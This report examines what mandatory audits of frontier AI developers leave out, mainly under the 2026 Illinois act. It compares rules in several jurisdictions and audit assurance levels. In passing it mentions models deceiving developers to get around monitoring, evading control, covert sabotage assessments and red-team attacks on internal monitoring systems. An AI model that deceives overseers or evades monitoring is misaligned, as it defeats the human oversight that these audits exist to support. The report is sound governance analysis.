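# What Mandatory Audits of Frontier AI Leave Out, and Whether the Exclusions Should Be Made Public

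## How an AI audit works and how parts fall outside it

An audit of a frontier AI developer is an independent examination of a company that builds AI models at or near the state of the art, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The auditor compares the company's claims or conduct with set criteria and states a conclusion. Until now, developers have mostly arranged such outside reviews voluntarily. On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. Lawyers at the firm Skadden note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) that California and New York had stopped short of requiring audits.

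The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not include what went unexamined in its list of required contents for an audit report. An auditor might write that the developer has "substantially complied", which is the act's wording, then describe the company's internal controls, list the people who did the work and sign. A hospital that wants to build on the model may be worried about how the developer trained it, including what data went in and what behavior was rewarded, but find neither in the report. The auditor may have spent a month on the training records and found nothing worth mentioning, or nobody may have opened them. "Substantially complied" could be written in either case. The auditor must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, which may give the hospital some clues.

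### Audits, evaluations and inspections

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how such an audit could run. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have some stake in the growth of auditing. The auditor and developer sign a contract that fixes the scope, which is the set of components, risks, time period and obligations the audit is meant to cover. The auditor gets access to systems and records, gathers evidence from documents, tests and interviews, and checks the developer's claims against that evidence. The developer sees draft findings and can correct factual errors. The auditor then writes the report, and the parties decide how much of it outsiders will read.

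A model evaluation is a smaller thing. The evaluator gives a model tasks and measures what it does, for instance whether it can write working code to break into a computer. Auditors use such measurements as evidence, but they have more to ask. Suppose a developer claims that it tested a model's hacking ability before release and that the result fell below its own danger threshold. An evaluator can rerun the test. An auditor would also want to know whether the tested model is the one now on sale, whether the developer dropped any unfavorable runs, and whether the executive who approved the release had seen the result. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, to include measurements of a company as well as of a model. The narrower sense is the common one.)

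A government inspector works for the state and acts on legal powers, while an auditor works under a contract. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The legislature forbade any payment that depends on the audit's result and barred each side from holding a financial interest in the other. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a ban on result-based pay is enough, since an auditor can still suspect that next year's contract depends on this year's findings. They still prefer private auditors to government ones, arguing that private firms can pay higher salaries and grow faster, and that dispersing authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

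The regulator's role is mostly to read the audit report and sue over violations. Developers in Illinois must send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for each later one. The public gets a summary and the redacted report on the developer's website. The public includes customers, insurers and investors, as well as people who will never use the model but may be affected by it. Most of them will not know how little the auditor may have agreed to check. Exclusions that readers can't see widen what Brundage and colleagues call the expectations gap, in which people believe an audit guarantees more than the auditor's mandate covers.

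### Scope, assurance and materiality

An audit's scope is separate from its assurance, which is the confidence it gives a reader that its conclusion is true. An auditor who spends three months on a single content filter may reach a very reliable conclusion, but only about that filter. Another who interviews someone in every department covers the whole company but provides less assurance, because the findings depend mostly on what staff chose to say.

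Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits:

- At the lowest, the auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. Their rough guess at the cost is $300,000 to $600,000. Such an audit can turn up glaring faults, but it cannot detect a system or training run that the company never disclosed.
- One level up, the auditor works for months and relies mainly on direct evidence, for perhaps $1 million or more. Problems in the systems that the auditor did not sample can still slip through.
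- At the third level everything the company does is presumptively in scope, and the engagement runs for years.
- The highest level is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

In January 2026 the top two levels were judged not yet feasible, so for now every audit leaves a good deal unexamined.

An audit at the lowest level can be quite limited. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at their lowest level. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR worked mainly from the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and mostly did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. An outsider who asks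 pointed questions can still catch bad reasoning this way, but is much less likely to catch a false answer.

A matter is material if it is important enough to change the decision of a reader who relies on the audit. Some hospitals and insurers would care if an auditor skipped the reward signals that shaped a model's behavior, but none would care if the auditor skipped the bot that books the developer's meeting rooms. Materiality therefore depends on who is reading, and no one has defined it precisely for AI. Auditors in Illinois must describe "material deviations" from the act, but the legislature defined neither that phrase nor "substantially complied". Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues find no comparable agreement on how much an AI system must change before an old audit conclusion needs another look.

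### What an auditor could examine

Brundage and colleagues list nearly forty kinds of material that a developer could give an auditor access to, from model weights to casual conversations with employees. Most of these belong to one of eight parts of the developer's work.

| Part | What it is | What an auditor could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and training stages | The data, code, reward signals and successive stages that produce a model | Samples of the data, training logs, saved intermediate versions, records of computing power used |
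| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output | Who can reach the stored copies; whether the model on sale matches the audited one |
| Safety testing | The developer's own tests for dangerous abilities and behavior | Test questions, scoring rules and output logs; a rerun of some tests |
| Deployment configurations | The settings around a model in use: system prompt (its standing instructions), filters, tools, permissions, version served | Live settings against tested settings; the model with its filters off |
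| Internal use | The developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones | An inventory of internal models and tools, their permissions, logs of their activity |
| Security | Protection of weights, research and customer data against theft and tampering | Access controls, alerts, incident records, trial break-ins |
| Governance | Who decides on training and release, and who can stop them | Board minutes, release checklists, escalation messages, staff interviews |
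| Outside suppliers | Cloud providers, data vendors and others on whom the developer relies | Contracts, the supplier's own audit reports, direct inquiries |

The last row is awkward in practice because a developer can open its own files to an auditor but needs the cloud company's permission to let the auditor into a data center that company runs.

The parts also depend on one another, so a good result for one is weaker evidence about the rest than a reader might hope. Gomez and colleagues, who write about audit departments inside AI companies, sort audits by whether they examine the model, the systems around it or the governance above it. The gaps they identify in each type also apply to audits by outsiders. Testing a model does not protect its weights from theft. Checking the surrounding systems can show that the company would notice an attempt to trick the model into misbehaving, but not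 how often such attempts succeed. Governance can look sound on paper while the technical controls fail. They give the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau that had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known software flaws unpatched, which attackers used in its 2017 data breach.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake an auditor or reader makes by judging a whole company from one part of it. They describe a developer whose public service has strong logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but whose weight storage and training machines are less well protected. An auditor who looks only at the public service will correctly report that its controls are good, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those controls.

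Around the start of 2026, outside scrutiny focused heavily on the first of Gomez and colleagues' three levels. They found that it largely did not cover risks from internal use before release. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors concentrated on technical systems, often just models, and seldom looked at company practices. Some developers have since given outsiders more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which OpenAI offers evaluators source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

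### Three ways a part falls outside

A carve-out, or exclusion, is any part of the developer's systems or conduct that the audit does not examine, whatever the reason. Carve-outs arise at different times, and a reader who knows when one arose knows whom to ask about it.

A **legal exclusion** is something left out of an audit by the law that requires it. For example, the Illinois General Assembly excluded lawful federal government activity from its act's definition of catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with the act has no duty to examine that activity.

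**Agreed exclusion.** A developer and its auditor can agree to leave something out when they set the audit's scope. ITPro reports that METR's two assessments at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired behavior. Smaller runs are outside that focus. Of the other three firms, Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, Goodfire will analyze models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of these is an audit under the Illinois act, but they show how a contract can limit an assessor to one part of a company's work. Where no rule sets a minimum, the two parties decide nearly all of the scope by contract. For example, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, commits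 them to using outside auditors or evaluators, but according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* it contains no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

An **access limitation** occurs when a matter is within the audit's scope but the auditor cannot see or test it. According to a Russian-language report, the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets it withhold particular information from Apollo's six specialists for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property.

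In practice, these categories will overlap. Suppose a developer makes clear before signing that it will never show its reward signals to outsiders, and the auditor, who wants the job, leaves training out of the scope. The exclusion is formally agreed, but the developer has in effect refused access, and a reader who knew that would probably trust the company less. This is a good reason to record both what is missing and why. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to do this, and they list lack of resources, irrelevance and denial of access as possible reasons.

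Even an honest and careful list of exclusions covers only what the auditor knows is missing, and better drafting cannot fix this. If a company hides a training run, the auditor cannot list it, even though it is an access limitation by the definitions above. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the task of confirming that nothing material is missing, and they treat it as the central difficulty of audits at the higher levels.

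### Redaction is something else

Redaction is the removal of text from a report before others see it. The auditor may still have seen everything that was removed. Under the Illinois act, for instance, the auditor has a right to the unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. A redacted paragraph about weight security may describe weeks of careful testing that the auditor took fully into account. If the audit had excluded weight security, there would be no such testing to report. Redaction is therefore usually the less serious problem for someone deciding how far to trust the conclusion, though the reader has to take the auditor's word for what was removed.

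Apollo is to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. The-geek.ru reports that OpenAI can demand the removal of confidential data and some of the evidence, but cannot suppress conclusions just because they are unfavorable. In Illinois, a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as those same concerns allow.

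An exclusion can also be redacted, which is the worst outcome for a reader. If the auditor writes "we did not examine the training data" and the developer strikes the sentence out, outside readers can't tell whether the redaction hides an exclusion or a finished test.

Anyone who sets, carries out or reads an audit therefore has to start by finding the exclusions, which means reading the law and, where possible, the contract, as well as the report. The next step is to work out how each exclusion affects the audit's conclusion. Many will have no effect. The auditor has to report the ones that do, with reasons, in terms a reader can act on. It is better to decide last who should see that report and whether the law should require its publication, because it is hard to weigh the harm of publishing a list of exclusions before knowing what would be on it.

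## What current laws leave outside the audit

Training pipelines and deployment configurations can fall outside the audit required by the Illinois act, although the act does not exempt either by name. They can be excluded through the act's opening definitions and through Section 10(d), which defines the audit's subject as "compliance with the requirements of this Section".

Those words are easy to misread. An auditor in Illinois has to establish whether a company complied with one section of a statute. This will often mean examining a model, and sometimes how the company trained it, but only as far as the company's duties under that section require. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says in its full title that Illinois now requires "third-party audits of AI models", though the body of the alert is more exact.

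Readers can find the exclusions in a law like this by asking, for each defined term, what a developer could do that falls just outside it.

### How large the model and the company must be

The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning. A company that spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. This prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

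The definition is weaker on small models trained to reproduce the answers of larger ones, a technique called distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's legislators at first covered distilled models in the RAISE Act but left them out of the final version. Illinois uses the same definition as that final version. A distilled model that took 10^24 operations to train is therefore probably outside the audit, even if it serves most of the developer's customers. A regulator could argue that the operations used to train the large model should count too, but the legislature did not list distillation among the things to include in the total.

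The audit requirement also depends on the company's revenue. Only a developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year has to hire an auditor or write a frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Revenue is a rough stand-in for danger. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model well past the threshold and sell almost nothing for a year. It would have to report serious incidents and publish a short notice covering details such as the model's languages and intended uses, but it would not have to hire an auditor.

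The revenue test also delays audits. A company that first earns more than $500 million in 2028 becomes a large developer on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty begins 90 days later, on April 1. Models it trained and released in 2028 may be more than a year old before an auditor looks at anything. Government laboratories seem to be outside the act entirely, because a developer must be a "person," which the legislature defined to include only individuals, businesses and other nongovernmental groups.

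### Which disasters count

The framework is by definition a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so anything that is not a catastrophic risk has no required place in the framework, and the auditor has no duty to look for it. To qualify, a risk has to be foreseeable and material. It must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion, and in which a frontier model does one of the following:

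- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The model must also contribute materially to the harm.

If criminals used a model to take $6,000 each from 200,000 people, the losses would come to $1.2 billion, but a developer could reasonably argue that these were 200,000 incidents and not one. Bad medical advice is not on the list, however many patients it harms. The hospital that wants to build on the model would therefore learn nothing from the audit about wrong dosages, which it probably cares about more than nerve agents.

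If hackers direct a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, their direction counts as human oversight, so the part of the definition that deals with cyberattacks doesn't cover the attack. The developer may well test for this kind of misuse anyway and include the tests in its framework, but the act doesn't require it to.

The legislature then added three exceptions: lawful federal activity, harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not contribute materially, and information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Under a separate provision, a fall in share prices is not damage to property, so an AI-driven stock market crash would not count by itself.

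An auditor is most likely to encounter the exception for public information, because the developer applies it itself, one answer at a time. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone grow a pathogen. An employee decides that forty of the model's answers are no more dangerous than a textbook and marks them harmless, which brings the total of dangerous answers below the developer's threshold. An auditor who sees only that total has accepted the employee's forty decisions without knowing about them. It would be better to ask for the answers the employee marked harmless and check a sample against textbooks.

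### When a model counts as deployed

To deploy a model, under the act, is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Making it available mainly for research, development or evaluation doesn't count. (The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same exception without the word "researching". A developer that lends an unreleased model to a university for a research project may therefore be deploying it in New York but not in Illinois.)

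This mainly affects the transparency report, which a developer must publish when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. In that report, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that keeps a model for its own engineers, or shares it with a few outside testers, doesn't have to publish a report, so an auditor checking that the required reports exist would not look for one on that model.

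Changes to a model already on sale raise a similar problem. The developer must produce a new report only when it has "substantially modified" the model, and it sets out the criteria for that in its own framework. If a developer lets its chatbot run code and spend money on a customer's behalf without changing the weights, many people would think this a bigger change than another week of fine-tuning. But if the developer's criteria cover only retraining, it can say that no new report is due, and the auditor may have little basis for disagreeing. Deployment configurations mostly fall outside the audit in this way because the legislature wrote nothing about system prompts, filters, tools or permissions.

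### The company's own promises as the yardstick

The law leaves out the training process in a different way. Section 10(a) requires the developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, such as setting danger thresholds, applying safeguards, reviewing the safeguards before release, and using outsiders to assess risks. Training data and reward signals are not among the ten, but the audit covers them if the developer has promised something about them.

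Two developers might both worry that a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. One writes in its framework that it removes certain virology papers from the training data. Its auditor has to check whether the company did so by examining the data, or at least the filter's records. The other developer writes that it will test the finished model on virology questions and block the dangerous answers. Its auditor reads the test results and tries the block, but does not examine the training data. Both companies can comply fully with the act, and the auditors' conclusions would read the same, even though only the first audit covers any part of the training process.

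A vague framework therefore makes an audit easy to pass. An auditor can check whether a developer ran a named filter on every data source, but has very little to measure if the developer committed only to "appropriate" data filtering. New York's law requires slightly more, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten matters. DLA Piper finds that Illinois generally took the more robust version where the California and New York laws differed, but in this case it used California's looser verb and left out "in detail".

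An auditor may have some room to go further. The audit report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which would ordinarily include controls over who can change the reward signals. DLA Piper points out that the act does not define internal controls, and thinks the clause probably refers to the controls the company uses to carry out its framework. The auditor would then still be checking the company against its own promises, whereas a broader reading could let the audit cover much of the training process. No one has carried out an audit under the act yet, so nobody knows which reading auditors will adopt, but the developer pays for the audit and will probably prefer the narrower one.

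The developer must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers this rule because it is in Section 10. If a company tells the public that it never trains on certain data, an auditor could check that claim, wherever the company made it. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so an auditor would need evidence about what the company knew.

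### What stays inside

Internal use is better covered than the definition of deployment suggests. The framework must address catastrophic risk from the developer's use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of these risks. The auditor must therefore check internal use even when the public has never heard of the model.

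The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights against theft and tampering, from inside or outside the company. An audit that covered only the public product, or that excluded everything before release, would be incomplete. If a developer proposes either limit when the two sides settle the scope, the auditor can cite the act.

### Duties outside Section 10

The audit doesn't extend past Section 10, and several of the developer's duties come later in the law. Under Section 15, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to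 incidents, so the auditor will read the procedure and may ask for examples of its use. Reporting on time is a separate duty, which the auditor doesn't have to check.

This exclusion is odd. A late or missing incident report is among the most useful things an outsider could discover about a developer, and an auditor could check for one quickly by comparing the company's internal incident log with the reports it sent to the state. The act doesn't prevent an auditor from making this comparison, and a developer with nothing to hide could ask for it. But a finding that a company "substantially complied" does not show that anyone made the comparison.

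The audit does not cover Section 20, which protects employees who report dangers, so the auditor need not find out whether the company punished anyone for speaking up. It also leaves out Section 18, which deals with the developer's registration with the state.

### What "substantially complied" lets through

Even within Section 10, what an audit reports depends heavily on how the auditor reads two terms the act does not define, "substantially complied" and "material deviations". If a company followed its framework on nine of the ten matters and neglected the tenth, one auditor could report a material deviation while another could consider the neglect too small to mention. Readers of the second report would not learn about it.

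In 2024, California lawmakers passed a bill with stricter wording, SB 1047. It too would have required an annual independent audit, but the audit report would have had to include any noncompliance the auditor identified, material or not. The audit would also have covered duties that applied before the developer started to train a model, when it had to protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down fully. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

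### Complying by way of a federal standard

Under Section 17 of the Illinois act, a developer can comply by meeting a federal standard instead. The state's emergency management agency designates the federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify, and the developer declares which one it will follow. The developer then complies with the act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates the act.

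The agency can designate a federal document only if the document provides for incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to the state's and aims to deal with catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. The document must also require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting".

An audit under the federal route would cover different subjects from the ones in Section 10. It would include incident reporting, which the Illinois audit omits. But it could leave out the security of weights, the quality of governance and the truth of the company's public statements, because these are not clearly part of an "assessment of catastrophic risks". The federal requirements have to be substantially equivalent to or stricter than those of Illinois, which may be enough to keep these subjects in the audit, but a regulator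 would have to insist on it. Someone reading an audit report after 2028 should therefore first find out whether the developer chose the federal route, because two reports filed in the same state in the same year could cover different subjects.

New York has a narrower provision. There a federal standard can replace only the duty to report incidents.

### California and New York

California has arranged for auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Its main law on frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has applied since January 2026 and contains no audit duty. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, under which a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides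 that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit as a condition of doing business in the state. (GovBuddy's own summary at the top of the page still describes a state AI commission that the legislators had dropped. Trackers like this are handy for finding a law but a poor place to look for its exclusions.)

Legislators also narrowed the audit during drafting. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version in which an auditor could check whether a model complied with state law or assess it against an advanced safety standard. In a later draft, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the auditor determines whether a system meets the minimum safety, reliability and other requirements necessary to comply with state law. In the final version, the auditor assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for compliance, and can report favorably on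 those without establishing whether the model is safe.

Since the audit is voluntary, the developer can choose which of its systems to have audited. It may want an audit to help defend itself against lawsuits. CalMatters reproduces an early version of the bill that would have given developers of certified models a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued them over injury or property damage. The legislature dropped the presumption, but under the final law an audit that followed a recognized standard is still relevant in court, though not conclusive. Developers therefore still have some incentive to buy an audit, and one that does so to help its defense has a reason to leave its weaker systems out.

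New York came closer to having a mandatory audit. The RAISE Act's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had included third-party review of safety plans among four things that AI companies should do. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* lists independent compliance audits among the duties in the Assembly bill of March 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, as first introduced in that chamber, covers an "audit report" in its definition of permitted redactions. The final law has no audit duty. It mentions third parties only as a topic for the framework and in the transparency report, where a large developer states the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

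Accounts differ on when the audit duty disappeared. MultiState says an amendment removed it before the governor negotiated her changes in December 2025. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, a news report from June 2025, still lists third-party audits among the duties in the bill the legislature had just passed. MultiState is probably right, since it compares the versions with Bores's list point by point, and a reporter on a deadline could easily have worked from an older draft. The timing shows whether the governor or the legislators gave up the audits, but it doesn't change what a developer must do today.

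New York is considering the question again. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill on third-party verification of developers' compliance. The bill went to the Senate's technology committee, according to the bill tracker Smith Moses (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require an independent audit of general-purpose models either. Developers must evaluate models with "systemic risk" and reduce the risks. A model is presumed to belong to this category starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can also run its own evaluations.

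The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, or to systems and models built solely for scientific research. Because of the words "exclusively" and "solely", a company can't take a commercial model outside the act by also selling it to an army or a university. The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Read strictly, this exclusion could leave most of the training process outside the act until release.

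The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers some of what the act leaves out. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. In the text that the Commission published in July 2025, they also agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any.

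Both conditions leave a lot to the company's judgment. The company decides whether a new model is as safe as the old one, and an outside evaluator might dispute that. But the company has to explain to the AI Office how it met the condition, so the office learns that the evaluation didn't happen and why. In Illinois and New York, a developer has to report how much outsiders took part but doesn't have to give reasons. However, the Code's evaluators only test models, which is less than an auditor in Illinois has to do.

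### The White House accord and Congress

Of the American documents, only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence names training and deployment when describing what companies must control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models "during training and deployment" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. It also promises an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee this work. As written, the accord could let an outsider examine parts of training that an Illinois auditor never sees.

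The outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company decides to check its models for hacking ability once, at the end of training, and does so, the control is operating as intended. The accord does not require anyone to assess whether one check is enough. Because the accord uses the word "evaluator", a company that hires a firm to run tests on one model may also believe that it has kept its promise, even though no one has examined its governance or internal use.

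The accord has no legal force, and according to Mondaq it does not specify who qualifies as independent or whether anyone must publish the results. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. These standards may eventually fill some of the gaps. For now, the accord cannot serve as a federal substitute under the Illinois act, even if the state's emergency management agency were willing to call it a guidance document, because it contains no rules on reporting incidents and does not require an audit of incident reports.

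Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". According to DLA Piper in July 2026, it would require the federal government to license and oversee verification organizations, which large frontier developers would then hire to audit them. Licensing auditors doesn't determine what they must examine. If Congress leaves that to the contract, developers and auditors will go on agreeing most of the exclusions between themselves. Virginia has so far only told its officials to study whether a system of verification organizations would work. The signatories of the White House accord said it "may make sense" to turn their commitments into law over time. If lawmakers copied the accord's current wording, the audit would explicitly cover training, but still not whether the controls are adequate.

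### The laws compared

| Law or commitment | What an outsider checks | What stays outside | How it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, audits from 2028 | The developer's compliance with Section 10, including its own framework | Smaller models and companies; harms that are not catastrophic risks; timely incident reports; treatment of whistleblowers; training methods and deployment settings that no duty or promise reaches | Definitions; an audit limited to one section; a framework that the developer writes; possibly a federal substitute |
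| California, SB 53 and SB 813 | Nothing compulsory; internal controls, if the developer chooses an audit | Whatever the developer prefers not to submit; whether the model itself is safe | No duty to undergo an audit; a narrow definition of the audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing compulsory | The whole of what an audit would cover | Lawmakers removed the audit duty during drafting |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Compliance with safety duties that began before training | Models below the size and cost thresholds | Definitions, and then the veto |
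| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (text of July 2025) | Models, through independent evaluations, where the developer has signed the Code's safety chapter | Exclusively military systems; pure research; most company governance; models with no outside evaluation | Exclusions in the act; the Code's two conditions for going without evaluators |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Whether the company's controls operate as the company intended | Whether the controls are good enough; companies that did not sign | Voluntary wording, with no minimum scope |
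| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Large frontier developers, through federally licensed auditors | Not settled | Depends on the final text and the licensing rules |

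## What auditors are not shown, and why

Even when the law requires an audit to cover a subject, the auditor still needs access to the evidence. In Illinois, the auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read files on its premises, forbid notes or copies, and insist on confidentiality, but only to protect business secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

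These conditions affect how the auditor handles the material. The Illinois General Assembly wrote no exception that lets a developer withhold necessary material because it is secret. If a developer objects that its reward signals are a trade secret, the auditor can reply that this is a reason to read them in a secure room.

### What the access clause leaves open

The word "materials" poorly describes some of what an auditor needs, such as access to a running service or to engineers. The legislature seems to have had in mind things that can be copied or carried away, such as documents, logs and even model weights, when it listed the security conditions. A developer could hand over the records of its filter settings but refuse to let the auditor send test questions to the live product, or supply the minutes of its safety committee but refuse interviews with the members.

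The auditor would probably win that argument, though no court has interpreted the clause yet. The act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and questioning staff is an ordinary part of auditing. The report must also assess how the company empowers the senior people responsible for compliance, and an organization chart won't show whether the head of safety can stop a release in practice.

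The act doesn't say who decides what is necessary. If an auditor asks for every run of a hacking test and the developer replies that the summary is enough, the act provides no procedure for settling the dispute. Its list of punishable violations doesn't include refusing access. The list does include failing to have the required audit, and the Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary evidence doesn't count as one. The auditor can't sue under the act. Even for the smallest company required to have an audit, the maximum fine for a first violation is only about 0.2% of annual revenue.

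An auditor can refuse to sign, but the developer can then look for someone less demanding. Brundage and colleagues want disputes over access to go quickly to an independent mediator, and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An auditor could write both terms into the contract before starting work.

The material an audit requires also depends on what the developer has promised in its framework. A developer that promised nothing about its training data can argue, perhaps correctly, that the data is irrelevant to the audit and refuse to show it.

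Because of the limits on notes and copies, an auditor who had to leave every page behind may have little to show if the Attorney General asks a year later why they considered the security of the model weights adequate. The act requires the developer to keep the full audit report, but not the evidence that the auditor read. A sensible contract would have the developer store a sealed, indexed copy of that evidence on its own premises.

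### A scale of access

In Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), higher assurance comes with more access for the auditor. At the lowest level, the auditor has "black-box" access, sending a model questions and reading its answers. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and "white-box" access gives a full view. Each level includes the access below it.

| Level | Duration | Systems | Records and interviews | What the auditor takes on trust |
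|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with the model's written reasoning and the option of switching filters off | Organization chart; company statements about training; interviews with key staff about who reports to whom | Most of what the company says, including that its documents match its practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use | Safety arguments, release decisions, past incidents, some training data; interviews in safety, security, policy and product teams | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
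| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Any process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety and security | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection, weights and live configurations | Several independent teams with full access; inspections and interviews at short notice | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |

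The levels differ, for example, in how thoroughly an auditor checks a company's claim that it has no undisclosed training runs. An AAL-1 auditor accepts the claim. An AAL-2 auditor can look at records of computing use but could still miss a hidden run. An AAL-3 auditor accounts for the company's computing power in enough detail to find any large undisclosed run, and AAL-4 is meant to catch fairly small ones too.

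Only AAL-1 was achievable when Brundage and colleagues published the scale in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardizing methods. With heavy caveats, they guessed early 2027 and late 2027 for the top two levels.

The Illinois act does not specify a level, but it requires auditors to assess internal controls across the company. AAL-1 gives them little information beyond a single system, so they would have to take the company's word for most of what the act covers. Something close to AAL-2 seems to be the minimum for an honest Illinois audit, at least for records and interviews.

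### What developers have shown outsiders so far

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes members' practice, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. The wording is close to the Illinois clause, but under the Forum's principle an assessor has to justify each request, whereas the Illinois auditor starts with a right to everything reasonably necessary. *Third-Party Assessments* covers tests of models and explicitly excludes audits and legal compliance, so a developer that cites this principle to a statutory auditor is applying it beyond its intended scope.

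METR's access at Anthropic grew a good deal over the following year. For a review published in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That same month, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member finished three weeks of attacks on some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and reported several new vulnerabilities.

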